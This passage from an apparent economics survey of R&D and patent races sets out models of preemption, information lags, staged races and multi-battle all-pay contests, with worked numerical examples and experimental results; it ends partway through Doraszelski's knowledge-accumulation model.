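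In the equilibrium given by the paper's Proposition 3, a follower that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader finishes in single steps. If the follower is one step behind and the finish is near enough, the follower chooses at random between quitting and taking two steps, and the leader chooses at random between taking one step and taking two. If the firms are level and the finish is near enough, both take two steps in every period.

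Level firms sprint even when they don't need to. Suppose each has one step left. A single step would complete the work, but a rival that took two would then have more experience and win the patent outright. Both therefore take two steps and tie, and each expects 10 − 3 = 7. The same is true with two steps left. From three or four steps away they need two sprints, which leaves each an expected profit of 4, and from five or six steps away they need three, which leaves 1. With k steps left, each of two level firms expects

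T(k) = V/2 − n(k)c₂,

where n(k) is half of k, rounded up. From seven steps away, four sprints would cost 12 for half of a prize of 20, so both would lose money by sprinting all the way.

Within six steps of the finish, then, both firms can stay in the race as long as they are level. If one gets ahead, the other may still drop out, because without luck a firm that stays behind wins nothing.

### One step behind

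Suppose the leader has two steps left and the follower has three. The table shows each firm's expected profit from that point on, with the leader's first.

| | Follower quits | Follower takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes one step | 18, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Leader takes two steps | 17, 0 | 17, −3 |

If the leader takes one step and the follower takes two, each firm has one step left. That position is worth 7 to each firm, before subtracting what it has just spent. If the leader takes two steps, it finishes and wins regardless of what the follower does.

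No pair of definite choices is stable here. If the leader were sure the follower would quit, it would take only one step to save money, and a follower that foresaw this would sprint. If the leader were sure the follower would sprint, it would sprint too, and the follower would do better to quit. In equilibrium, each firm therefore randomises, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

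The leader takes one step with probability p and two steps otherwise, while the follower quits with probability q and sprints otherwise. A sprint costs the follower 3 and gains it a position worth 7 if the leader takes one step, so it breaks even when 7p − 3 = 0, or p = 3/7. Two steps are worth 17 to the leader whatever the follower does, and one step is worth 18q + 6(1 − q). These are equal when q = 11/12. The follower therefore sprints one time in 12. The sprint succeeds only if the leader takes one step, so the follower draws level with probability 1/12 × 3/7 = 1/28.

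The same reasoning works further from the finish. Suppose the leader has k + 1 steps left and the follower k + 2. If the leader takes one step and the follower two, they are level with k steps left each, so the follower is indifferent when

p = c₂ / T(k).

For the leader, sprinting wastes c₂ − 2c₁ if the follower quits, because it could have covered the same ground in single steps. If the follower sprints, the leader's own sprint keeps it a step ahead. Write L for the value of that lead, with k − 1 steps left to the follower's k. The leader is indifferent when

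q(c₂ − 2c₁) = (1 − q)(L − T(k) − c₂ + c₁).

In the example L is 20, because the leader has already finished. Working outwards from there gives the chances at every distance:

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader takes one step | Follower quits | Follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 30% | 80% | 6.0% |
| 2, 3 | 43% | 92% | 3.6% |
| 3, 4 | 43% | 89% | 4.8% |
| 4, 5 | 75% | 92% | 6.3% |
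| 5, 6 | 75% | 91% | 7.0% |
| 6, 7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, catching up would leave the firms with five steps each. That position is worth only 1 to the follower and would cost 3 to reach, so the follower quits for certain.

In these positions the follower can draw level but never becomes the favourite, although Fudenberg and colleagues describe the information lag as a source of leapfrogging. Once level, both firms sprint to the finish and tie. A follower could go on to take the lead only in some longer races, where level firms also randomise.

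### Why the follower expects nothing

When the follower is three steps away and the leader has two left, the follower draws level one time in 28 and then has an even chance of winning. It therefore wins the patent about one time in 56, so its expected winnings are 20/56, or 0.36. It pays 3 for a sprint one time in 12 and another 3 for the final sprint one time in 28, so its expected cost is also 0.36 and its expected profit is zero.

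The leader's mix of single steps and sprints is stable only if it leaves the follower with nothing to gain by sprinting. If the leader took single steps more than 3/7 of the time, the follower would make money by sprinting and would do so every time, and the leader would then want to sprint too. The leader expects to make 17, compared with 18 if it had no rival.

Being one step behind is worth nothing, so a follower two steps behind has no reason to compete. Suppose the follower has four steps left and the leader has two. The follower could sprint two steps by spending 3, but the leader would take at least one step in the same period, leaving the follower at best one step behind.

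### Longer races and larger prizes

When level firms are more than six steps from the finish, sprinting all the way is no longer profitable, and they may randomise among all three levels of effort. With a prize of 19 and seven steps left for each firm, a firm sprints about 80% of the time, takes one step 12% of the time and does nothing 7% of the time. Once their choices differ, one firm is ahead and the other usually quits. Such a race typically starts with a burst of research, followed by a monopoly. Both firms expect zero profit at the start, although either would make 12 alone. For some prizes, the paper also finds lopsided equilibria in which one of two level firms expects a profit.

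A larger prize lets a follower one step behind stay in the race when the finish is further away, and it makes the leader sprint more often. Fudenberg and colleagues add that it increases the follower's expected effort and the likelihood of leapfrogging. By their formula, this is true only at distances where the follower would have quit for certain with the smaller prize. Where the follower was already randomising, it quits more often. If the prize is 40 instead of 20, and the leader again has two steps left and the follower three, the leader takes one step 3/17 of the time and the follower quits 21/22 of the time, so the follower now draws level only about one time in 125. The leader would lose more than before by being caught, so a smaller risk that the follower will sprint is enough to make the leader hurry.

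### Shorter lags

Fudenberg and colleagues cut the period in half to see what effect the lag has. In each half-period, a firm can take half a step at a cost of 0.5 or a whole step at a cost of 1.5. The full distance and the prize stay the same. The model has the same form as before, but its unit is half a step, so the follower competes only if it is no more than half a step behind.

A follower with three steps left against a leader with two is now two units behind, and it quits at once. If it has two and a half steps left, it still randomises, but it sprints only one time in 22 and draws level about one time in 103. Halving the period again reduces the largest gap at which it will compete to a quarter of a step. As the lag goes to zero, so does that gap, and epsilon-preemption returns, with only exactly level firms still competing.

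The outcome depends on how much ground a firm can make up before its rival reacts, which is the difference between their speeds multiplied by the delay. In the model, the period is both the time a firm waits for news and the time during which it cannot change its chosen effort. A leader that saw the follower's effort immediately but needed six months to hire more researchers would be vulnerable in much the same way as one that learned of it six months late.

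*Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh contains the same product of lag and speed difference. Suppose a company's internal progress stays hidden for a time L. If the company develops at full speed 1 while its rival keeps to a slower pace g, it gains L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. Neither company quits in that model, but a longer lag makes it harder for both to keep to the slower pace.

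### How far the zero value can be trusted

Fudenberg and colleagues say that a small disadvantage need not reduce the follower's expected profit to zero if the discovery is uncertain enough and the information lag is long enough. They start from an infinite lag, under which neither firm ever learns what the other is doing, so each in effect chooses its effort at the outset. Lee and Wilde's model, in which discovery is memoryless, then applies, and it allows more than one firm to make a profit.

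A small disadvantage lowers a firm's expected profit much less in the random race than in the step race. Suppose two firms in the random race each spend 3 a year competing for a prize of 20, each has a hazard rate of 0.5, and there is no discounting. Each expects (0.5 × 20 − 3)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 7, the same as two level firms near the end of the step race. If one firm's hazard rate is only 0.45, its expected profit falls to 6.3. In the step race, falling one step behind cuts expected profit from 7 to zero. The slightly weaker firm in the random race still wins almost half the time, and a leader that never sees its rival's effort cannot respond to it.

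How much a small lag in experience hurts the follower therefore depends on how uncertain discovery is, how long the information lag lasts and how the hazard rate responds to research. The authors still expect the wider pattern to hold when discovery is random, with firms competing hard when they are close and the follower leaving when the gap is large.

### When progress is wholly private

With a lag of one period, each firm always knows roughly where its rival stands. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied firms that can observe only whether their rival has patented yet. Each firm's innovation becomes more valuable in jumps of random size at random dates, and the firm keeps these improvements secret. It pays a running cost for research and can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The firm that patents first gets more than the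 other.

A firm that sees its rival's effort late judges the danger of being beaten by how long the race has lasted. The longer it has lasted, the more progress the rival has probably made, and the more likely it is that the rival's next improvement will be enough to patent. In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate, a firm patents once its innovation is worth more than a certain threshold. This threshold falls over time, so a firm may patent an innovation in the fifth year that it would have kept improving in the first.

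If both firms can see each other's progress, each is willing to patent a little earlier to avoid being beaten, which makes the other willing to patent earlier still. The race then ends, at the latest, when the average value of the two innovations passes the level that the private threshold approaches only in the very long run. Secrecy therefore makes the race last longer on average.

Preemption in this model differs from preemption in the 1983 paper. Firms choose when to patent, and Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that patenting even a poor innovation is better than dropping out. The model therefore cannot show whether a follower would quit, but it shows how firms behave when neither knows which of them is the follower.

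*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) also lets firms vary their effort. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win, and the first is secret. As time passes, a firm becomes more confident that its rival has made the first breakthrough, but it never becomes certain, because a rival that had made it long ago would probably have won by now. For example, if the rival's hazard rate were a constant 10% a year before the first breakthrough and 15% after it, this belief would level off at two-thirds. As the belief grows, a firm that has not made its own first breakthrough gradually reduces its effort, while a firm that has made it works harder. The discouragement effect can therefore set in without any news of the rival, but it does not make firms quit in this model because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

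Kocourek also asked whether a firm would want to announce its first breakthrough if it could prove the breakthrough without giving away the technology. The announcement discourages a rival still working on its own first breakthrough, but it makes a rival that has already made one work harder. In his numerical results, firms announce immediately only if research is difficult, because the rival is then likely to stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they keep quiet, and a firm whose rival has already announced a breakthrough never reveals its own. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, add that very large rewards for winning can also lead firms to hide interim advances.

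## What changes when progress from stage to stage is random

A follower can catch up through effort that its rival sees too late. It can also catch up through luck, but only if the lucky event does not end the race. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore added a two-stage model, in which a firm must make a preliminary breakthrough before it can start work on the patentable design. The date of the breakthrough is random, and everyone learns of it immediately. A follower that makes the breakthrough first takes the lead, and its rival may then quit.

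### Two stages with fixed effort

As before, a firm either pays a fixed amount per unit of time or leaves the race for good. Suppose the prize is 10 and there is no discounting. Research costs each firm 4.5 per unit of time in the first stage and 4 in the second, and the hazard rate is 1 in both.

A firm alone in the second stage takes one unit of time on average to finish, so it expects to spend 4 to win the prize of 10, for a profit of 6. When two firms are in the second stage, the first to finish takes half a unit on average. Each firm then spends 2 on average and wins half the time, so its expected profit is 5 − 2 = 3.

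Now suppose one firm has made the breakthrough and the other has not. If the firm behind stays, it has an even chance of drawing level before the leader finishes, and drawing level is worth 3. It pays 4.5 per unit of time for half a unit on average, so its expected payoff from staying is 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75. It therefore does better to quit, even though it would win the patent a quarter of the time if it stayed.

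| Position | Expected profit if both stay to the end | Expected profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the breakthrough | −0.375 | +0.75 |
| Only this firm has it | +4.5 | +6 |
| Only the rival has it | −0.75 | 0 |

If two firms both stayed in the race to the end, each would lose 0.375, so the race can profitably support only one. Both still enter, because they are competing for a breakthrough worth 6 to the firm that makes it, since the other then quits. Each has an even chance of making the breakthrough and expects to spend 2.25 on the attempt, so each expects a profit of 0.75.

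A firm alone from the start would expect to spend 1.5, the same as the two firms' combined expected spending. Two firms spend twice as much per unit of time but finish the first stage in half the expected time, so the second firm doesn't raise the expected total. Competition would become wasteful only after the breakthrough, and by then one of the firms has left.

With these costs and hazard rates, when the prize is between 8.5 and 10.75, one firm could profit from running the whole race but two could not, and both firms enter throughout that range. Between 10.75 and 13, staying to the end would be profitable for both firms at the start, but the one that misses the breakthrough still quits. It stays only if the prize is above 13.

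### The three outcomes of Proposition 2

In this example a firm that starts early gains no lead, because its chance of a breakthrough does not depend on its experience. Proposition 2 covers a race in which the first-stage hazard rate rises with experience, while the second-stage rate stays constant. It states that there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The leader always does research, unless the follower makes the breakthrough early enough to drive it out. Depending on the numbers, the follower does one of three things:

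- It quits at the start.
- It competes until a certain date and then quits if nobody has made the breakthrough.
- It stays in, unless the leader makes the breakthrough while the follower still has little experience.

Small changes to the example produce all three. For the first, suppose a firm has to do groundwork for 0.25 units of time, at a cost of 1.125, before a breakthrough becomes possible. A lone firm now expects 1.5 − 1.125 = 0.375, and each of two level firms expects 0.75 − 1.125 = −0.375. Only one firm can profitably compete for the breakthrough, so the argument of Proposition 1 applies to that contest. Any head start makes the follower quit at once, even though it could have overtaken the leader by luck. A chance of leapfrogging therefore prevents epsilon-preemption only if the chance is worth its cost. This condition holds if the groundwork takes only 0.1 units of time, because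 each of two level firms then expects 0.3, and a slightly later start does not deter the follower.

The other two outcomes can be shown with an example that leaves out the groundwork and sets the first-stage hazard rate at 1 until a firm has two units of experience and 2 from then on. A firm with two units would stay in the race even after its rival's breakthrough, because staying is worth (2 × 3 − 4.5)/(2 + 1) = 0.5. A firm with between 1.74 and two units would also stay, to reach the higher hazard rate, while a firm with less than 1.74 would drop out.

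Suppose a follower starts one unit of time after the leader. Until the leader has 1.74 units of experience, a breakthrough by the follower would make the leader quit. The breakthrough is therefore worth 6 to the follower, which is good reason to spend 4.5 per unit of time trying for it. Once the leader has 1.74 units, it would stay even if the follower made the breakthrough, which is then worth only about 4.2 to the follower. The follower's own faster phase is still more than a unit of time away, so it quits. If it had started less than about half a unit behind, that phase would have been close enough to keep it in the race. It would then leave only if the leader made the breakthrough before the follower had 1.74 units of experience.

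Fudenberg and colleagues find it curious that the breakthrough can become less valuable to the follower as time passes. They compare this with a race for a patent on a product that a substitute will replace at a known date. If the hazard rate is instead constant in the first stage and rises in the second, both firms compete for the breakthrough, and the one that misses it quits either immediately or after a set time.

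### How effort changes with the gap

A firm in these examples cannot respond to bad news by slowing down. Vickers set out to generalise the two-stage model by letting effort vary. In his models, a firm that exerts effort x completes its next stage at hazard rate x and pays ½x² per unit of time, again without discounting. He began with the tug-of-war, where a firm wins the prize V by getting N stages ahead. Only the gap between the firms matters, so he could solve the model exactly.

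Let Q_n be the expected profit of a firm that is n stages ahead, with n negative for a firm that is behind, and let x_n be its effort. Its rival's effort is then x_(−n), and

Q_n = max over x of [x Q_(n+1) + x_(−n) Q_(n−1) − ½x²] / (x + x_(−n)).

The best effort turns out to be x_n = Q_(n+1) − Q_n. In other words, a firm's effort equals what it would gain by completing one more stage. Putting this back into the formula gives

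½x_n² = x_(−n) x_(n−1).

Replacing n with 1 − n leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so x_n = x_(1−n). A firm that is one stage ahead therefore works as hard as a level firm, and a firm that is one stage behind works as hard as one that is two ahead. It also follows that x_(−n) = x_(n+1), which turns the equation into

x_(n+1) / x_n = ½ × x_n / x_(n−1).

The ratio of one effort to the one before it is 1 for the first stage of lead and halves with every further stage. Efforts therefore fall in the sequence 1, 1, 1/2, 1/8, 1/64. A follower n stages behind makes 1/2^n of the leader's effort, so the leader completes the next stage with probability

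2^n / (1 + 2^n).

The table shows efforts as a fraction of the effort a firm makes when it is level with its rival. The last column assumes that a firm must complete many stages to win.

| Leader's gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader completes the next stage | Leader wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 80% | 96% |
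| 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 89% | 99.5% |

Effort falls as the gap widens because most of the prize is at stake while the firms are close. In a long contest, being level is worth about 20% of the prize to each firm. Getting one stage ahead raises that to 50%, and falling one behind reduces it to 4%. A firm three stages behind has almost nothing to lose and very little to gain from one more stage.

The leader slows down for a different reason. Without discounting, a firm with no rival saves money by going as slowly as possible, so a leader has less reason to hurry as its rival fades. Vickers points out that a monopolist in this model would work at a rate of zero. If delay reduced the firm's payoff, the leader would have a reason to keep its effort up, so the model is a better guide to the ratio between the two firms' efforts than to how much research gets done.

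Dividing the contest into more stages makes a lead matter more. Suppose a firm needs a lead of ten stages to win and is one stage ahead. Its rival makes half as much effort as it does. If each stage is split into four, the same lead is four stages long, and the rival makes a sixteenth of the leader's effort and about a thousandth of what it would make if the firms were level. As the stages get smaller, effort at any given lead approaches zero. When progress comes in many small steps, luck on any one of them matters little, and the outcome comes close to preemption. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for contests with bids, in which the side that is behind becomes fully discouraged as its rival's lead grows.

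### A race of three stages

Few competitions are tugs-of-war, and Vickers preferred a second model, in which the first firm to complete a given number of stages wins, as in the two-stage race of 1983. The cost of effort is the same as before, and a firm's effort again equals its gain from completing its next stage. The solution now depends on how many stages each firm has left, and he computed it numerically for firms with up to three stages left. The table gives a firm's effort as a multiple of the prize.

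| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Suppose the leader has one stage left and the follower two. Their efforts are 0.378 and 0.250, so the leader finishes first with probability 0.378/0.628 = 0.602. Otherwise the follower draws level, and each then has an even chance. The leader therefore wins with probability

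0.602 + 0.398 × 0.5 = 0.80.

If the follower has three stages left instead, the efforts are 0.170 and 0.069. The leader finishes before the follower completes a stage with probability 0.170/0.239 = 0.711. If it does not, the firms are in the position above, which the leader wins 80% of the time, so its overall chance is

0.711 + 0.289 × 0.80 = 0.94.

With two stages left against three, the same method gives the leader 77%.

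Most of this advantage comes from having less left to do. If both firms always worked equally hard, the leader would win 75% of the time with one stage left against its rival's two, 87.5% with one against three, and 69% with two against three. The difference in effort adds five to nine percentage points. Discouragement has a larger effect on spending, which depends on the square of effort. When a firm has three stages left and its rival has one, the firm's spending per unit of time is about 5% of what it was at the start, when both had three.

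Both firms work harder when the follower catches up. When a firm with two stages left draws level with a rival that has one left, its effort rises from 0.250 to 0.667 and its rival's from 0.378 to 0.667. But a firm sometimes works less hard as it nears the finish. Against a rival with three stages left, a leader with two left makes an effort of 0.308, but a leader with one left makes only 0.170, because the rival is too far behind to be much of a threat.

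### How general the pattern is

The squared cost function makes these calculations possible, and Vickers did not claim that his numbers hold for other costs. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) extended the analysis to a wider range of cost functions. It showed that in the tug-of-war the leader always makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In the race to complete a fixed number of stages, Harris and Vickers could show this only under certain conditions.

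Hammond (2022) reports in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* that when Harris and Vickers computed longer races, of up to ten stages, they found that the effort of level firms swings up and down with the number of stages left instead of rising steadily towards the finish. They also proved that a tug-of-war between identical firms has a symmetric equilibrium, but their simulations suggested that some cost functions also produce asymmetric ones. In the closely related game that Hammond solves, each equilibrium has its own position at which the players compete hardest, which need not be where they start. A player can therefore be discouraged from the outset, without having fallen behind, because both players expect its opponent to win.

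Grossman and Shapiro (1987) also studied races in which the time needed for each stage is random and memoryless. They too found that the follower spends less than the leader and so tends to fall further behind, a pattern called increasing dominance.

Experimental support is weaker. In a 2002 experiment, Zizzo had people play a ten-stage race in which the cost of effort was the square of the effort. According to Hammond, leaders clearly outspent followers only once a large gap had opened, and the 1987 paper's predictions did not do well. Unlike in the model, players had a budget of half the prize, which gave them a reason to save money for later rounds, and they paid a fixed sum per round instead of a cost that depended on how long the stage lasted. The result is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, against the prediction that even a small lead changes behaviour.

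### Why the follower slows down but does not quit

Randomness alone does not make a losing firm slow down instead of quitting. The loser of the first stage quits in the 1983 example, although progress is random, but continues at two-thirds of the leader's effort in Vickers's race. The two models also differ in what a little research costs. In the 1983 model, a firm pays the full rate or leaves. In Vickers's, effort x costs ½x², so halving the effort cuts its cost by three-quarters. The marginal cost at zero effort is zero, so some effort is worthwhile whenever completing another stage has any value.

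This also means that both firms can expect a profit at every position in Vickers's race. Even a firm with three stages left against a rival with one can expect a profit of about 1.4% of the prize. Proposition 1 requires the race to be too costly for two firms, and that condition is never met.

A small fixed cost would change that. With the prize set at 1, the follower in that position has an expected profit of 0.014, and the position lasts 1/0.239 = 4.2 units of time on average. If everything else stayed the same, a running cost of just over 0.003 per unit of time, perhaps for a laboratory the firm has to keep open, would wipe out that profit and make the follower quit. That is less than a tenth of the 0.045 that each firm spends per unit of time at the start of the race.

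A cost on the first unit of effort has a similar effect. Suppose that each unit of effort in the tug-of-war costs an extra amount α. A firm's gains from completing successive stages cannot add up to more than the prize, V, so fewer than V/α of them can be larger than α. If the contest is long enough, then at some gap the follower's next stage is not worth even the first unit of effort, and the follower stops. In Vickers's solution, a firm three stages behind gains only about 0.5% of the prize by completing its next stage, so a small α could be enough to stop it.

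Cheap effort alone does not keep a follower in the race. In Harris and Vickers's deterministic race with short turns, a very slow pace also costs almost nothing, yet the follower spends nothing because it is certain to lose. Random progress gives the follower's effort some value, and the cost function determines whether that value exceeds the cost.

### Followers that do drop out

Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, studied firms that can leave the race and that gain experience at random. As in Proposition 1, more experience improves a firm's chance of making the discovery, but the same spending no longer guarantees the same experience. Identical firms again have a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader never drops out and the follower quits only once the leader has a significant lead. Preemption therefore still occurs when learning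 is random, but it requires a larger lead, because a follower that is only a little behind has a reasonable chance of becoming the favourite.

The result that the follower quits depends on the firms being alike. Lippman and McCardle found that when progress is random, too, the leader may drop out instead if the two firms value the invention differently or if one is more efficient at research.

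## Races decided battle by battle

In Vickers's staged race, luck gives a firm that has fallen behind some reason to keep working. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) keeps the stages but removes the luck. Two firms fight a series of battles, and the first to win a set number takes the prize. Each battle is an all-pay auction, in which both firms choose their spending simultaneously, the higher spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Both firms learn who won before the next battle begins.

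### A single battle

Suppose two firms fight a single battle for a prize of 10. As in the bidding model of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, no pair of definite bids is stable, so the firms randomise. In the only equilibrium, each firm picks its bid uniformly at random between 0 and 10. A firm that bids 4 wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings are 4, the same as its bid. This is true of every other bid too. Each firm spends 5 on average, so their combined spending on average equals the prize.

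If winning is worth more to one firm than to the other, say H against L, neither bids more than L. The first firm could win for certain by bidding L, so it expects a profit of H − L, while the other expects nothing. The weaker firm bids zero with probability 1 − L/H. When it does bid, it wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning the battle is

L / (2H).

### A race to two wins

Now let the prize V go to the first firm to win two battles. If each has won one, the next battle decides who gets V. The firms together spend as much on that battle as the prize is worth, so being level at one win each is worth nothing to either of them.

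Suppose instead that A has won the first battle. If A also wins the second, it collects V. If B wins the second, the firms are level, a position worth nothing to B. B is therefore no better off winning than losing, so it spends nothing, and A takes the second battle and the prize at almost no cost.

In the first battle, the winner therefore gains a position worth V and the loser gets nothing. Both firms fight as if that battle were the whole race, because it effectively decides the race. The same argument applies to a race of any length between equal firms. In a race to 50 wins, the loser of the first battle gives up, although it needs only one win to draw level.

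A lead of one battle is the smallest possible, so this is a form of epsilon-preemption, but it is much more wasteful than the 1983 version. In Proposition 1, one firm starts ahead and the other never spends anything, whereas here the firms start level and their fight for the first lead costs them, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, attributes both the heavy early spending and the low spending later to the discouragement effect. Firms fight hard to win the first battle because the loser will then give up.

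### A prize for each battle

Suppose the winner of each battle also receives a smaller prize b, whatever happens in the rest of the race. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that in research b could be knowledge gained along the way, or a lower cost of making another product.

At one win each, the firms now fight over V + b and burn up all of it, so the level position is still worth nothing. But a firm that is one win behind can gain b by winning the second battle. The leader has V + b at stake, because it collects both prizes if it wins and expects nothing if it loses. The follower's chance of winning the battle is therefore

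b / (2(V + b)).

With V = 10 and b = 1, the follower has a 1 in 22 chance of winning the battle. It bids nothing 10 times in 11, and otherwise bids between 0 and 1. Winning the battle only brings it level with the leader, so its overall chance of winning the race is 1 in 44.

Konrad and Kovenock derive the same formula for a firm one win behind in a race of any length, if both firms value the prizes equally. They also find that a firm two or more wins behind has an even chance of winning the next battle. The table shows average spending per battle for the same two prizes.

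| Gap in wins | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower wins the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 2 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The follower spends about ten times as much when it is two behind as when it is one behind, because the leader has less to lose. Suppose the race is to three wins and the leader has two to the follower's none. If the leader loses the next battle, it is still one ahead, which is worth V, the same as outright victory. This battle can't change either firm's prospects of winning the main prize, so they fight only over b, on equal terms.

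Small stage prizes keep the follower spending and make every position in the race possible, but the early leader still nearly always wins. With these prizes, the loser of the first battle goes on to win 2.3% of races to two, 3.4% of races to three and 4.8% of races to five. Konrad and Kovenock's conclusion that a firm far behind catches up with considerable probability is true of closing a gap of three wins to one, but to draw level the follower must also win a battle from one behind, where the leader defends the whole of V. If b is as large as V, the follower wins the second battle a quarter of the time.

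Stage prizes also need not increase total spending if they are funded from the main prize. Two equal firms expect no profit at the start, so their expected total spending equals whatever the race is expected to pay out, however it is divided. Sela and Tsahi confirm this for races to two wins in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, but find that when the firms are unequal, moving some of the money into stage prizes raises total effort.

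### Unequal firms

If the prize is worth V_A to A and V_B to B, and A needs i more wins while B needs j, A's expected profit is

j V_A − i V_B,

except that it cannot fall below zero or rise above V_A. B's profit follows the same rule with the letters exchanged. Stage prizes do not appear in the formula, because the firms compete away whatever those prizes add.

A long race magnifies the effect of a small difference between the firms. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to A and 9 to B, there are no stage prizes, and the firms start level. A expects a profit of 1 if one battle decides the race, 2 in a race to two wins and 5 in a race to five. In a race to ten, A expects the full 10, because B gives up before the first battle. The outcome is the same if both value the prize at 10 but B pays a ninth more than A for the same effort.

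Under the formula, the firm that is behind can also have the higher expected profit. In one of Konrad and Kovenock's examples, the prize is worth 11 to A and 5 to B. If A still needs two wins and B needs only one, A expects a profit of 1 and B expects none. B still has a 55% chance of winning the race, but its average spending equals the value of that chance.

### Where the discouragement comes from

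In a race to two wins without stage prizes, the follower, B, could win the second battle with a tiny bid, since A bids almost nothing. B doesn't try because A would then fight as hard as B in the third battle, and B's spending there would use up everything it could hope to win. The threat of a faster leader, which deters the follower in Osborne's step race, plays no part here.

Anything that leaves level firms with some profit therefore gives the follower a reason to fight, even without stage prizes. Luck can do this, as in the battles Konrad considers, where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Level firms then spend less in total than the prize is worth, and with a prize of 10 each expects a profit of 2.5 from the deciding battle. A firm that is one win behind can gain that 2.5 by winning the second battle, while the leader would lose 7.5 by losing it. The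 follower spends a third as much as the leader and wins a quarter of the time.

A limit on spending can do the same. Suppose no firm can spend more than 3 on a battle. At one win each, both firms spend 3 and each wins half the time, so each expects 5 − 3 = 2. The follower therefore has 2 to gain from the second battle and the leader has 8 to lose, so the follower wins it one time in eight. The two-step maximum in the race with an information lag works the same way, which is why a follower one step behind sometimes sprints in that race.

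Deng and colleagues list uncertainty about costs among the factors that weaken discouragement. It can work similarly, because a firm that might have the lower costs in the last battle can expect some profit from reaching it. They also show that total spending depends on the rule for winning. In a race or a tug-of-war, only the number of wins on each side counts, so an early win keeps its value throughout. When battles involve some luck, total spending in these contests stays well below the prize, however long they run. If a firm must instead win a set number of battles in a row, a single loss wipes out its lead, and total spending approaches the full prize as the required run gets longer.

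The prospect of a ruinous fight can also discourage firms that are level. Konrad describes a version of the tug-of-war, based on work by McAfee, in which the loser suffers more harm than the winner gains. A firm one battle from victory then faces a rival with more at stake, so it expects no profit from getting that far. Neither firm has a reason to push towards the end, and both may spend nothing indefinitely.

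### What players do in experiments

Mago and Sheremeta (2016), in *Multi-Battle Contests*, had 36 students play the race to two wins 20 times each, against changing opponents, for a prize of 100 with no stage prizes. The theory predicts an average bid of 50 in the first battle and almost nothing afterwards. The students bid 16.7 on average in the first battle. In the second, first-battle losers bid an average of 24.7 and winners 34.0, and many races went to a third battle.

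Mago and Sheremeta suggest that players first decide roughly how much to spend on the whole race and then divide that amount among the battles, and that they also enjoy winning for its own sake. Enjoyment of winning a battle would act like a stage prize and could keep followers in the race. But it would also raise bids in the first battle, so it cannot explain why those bids were so low.

The theory does better when battles involve luck. In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) used battles in which a player's chance of winning equalled its share of the spending. Without stage prizes, the winner of the first battle spent 37.0 on the second and the loser 28.1. The loser spent less, as the theory predicts, but the predicted amount was only a third of the winner's spending.

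They then added a prize of 25 for each battle to the main prize of 100. Average spending per player over the whole race rose from 60.8 to 76.3. The share of races that ended after two battles fell only from 61% to 58%, whereas the theory predicts a fall from 75% to 63%. Followers were already fighting hard without the battle prizes, so there was little discouragement to remove.

A three-player tournament tests more directly whether people avoid a position that is worth nothing. In *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab* (Lauber, March and Sahm, 2026), each player met each of the others once, and a player with two wins took a prize of 600 points. In one version, every match was an all-pay auction. Suppose the second player beats the first in the opening match, and the third player then meets the loser. If the third player wins, the second and third players compete on equal terms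 for the whole prize in the last match, and their bids should total 600 points on average. The third player should therefore expect no gain from reaching the last match with a win, and should bid nothing against the first player.

In practice, third players bid almost twice as much as their opponents in this position and won 67% of the matches. Lauber and colleagues think the third players saw the loser of the opening match as easy to beat. The third players did bid less than when the first player had won the opening match, so they were somewhat discouraged, but much less than predicted.

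When third players won, they often ended up in the expensive last match. Across all-pay tournaments, they lost an average of about 100 points per tournament, while the other two players lost between 30 and 40. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Lauber and colleagues excluded tournaments with players who regularly spent points on matches that could not affect the result. Still, the losses suggest that the theory was right about how little the last match was worth to third players, even though it was wrong about whether they would fight to reach it.

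## Why a follower may stay in or work harder than the leader

In most of the staged races, firms work harder when the prize is closer, so the leader tends to pull away. Doraszelski studied a race without stages, in which past research keeps adding to a firm's chance of success. A firm that has already learned a lot has less need to work hard, and the follower often spends more than the leader.

### Knowledge that keeps working

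Each firm has a stock of knowledge z and adds to it at a rate u, which is its current effort. It also forgets at a rate δ, for instance because researchers leave. The stock therefore changes at the rate

ż = u − δz,

and the firm's hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ.

Current effort and accumulated knowledge thus contribute separately to the chance of discovery. Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. Cultures it started months ago may still produce the discovery, even if it starts no new ones. The exponent ψ determines whether each extra unit of knowledge adds less to the chance of discovery than the one before (ψ below 1), the same amount (ψ = 1) or more (ψ above 1). If γ is zero, knowledge has no effect and the model becomes Reinganum's memoryless race.

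Effort costs u^η/η, where η is greater than 1. If P is the winner's payoff and V is what the firm can expect from its current position, its best effort is

u = [λ(P − V) + ∂V/∂z]^(1/(η−1)).

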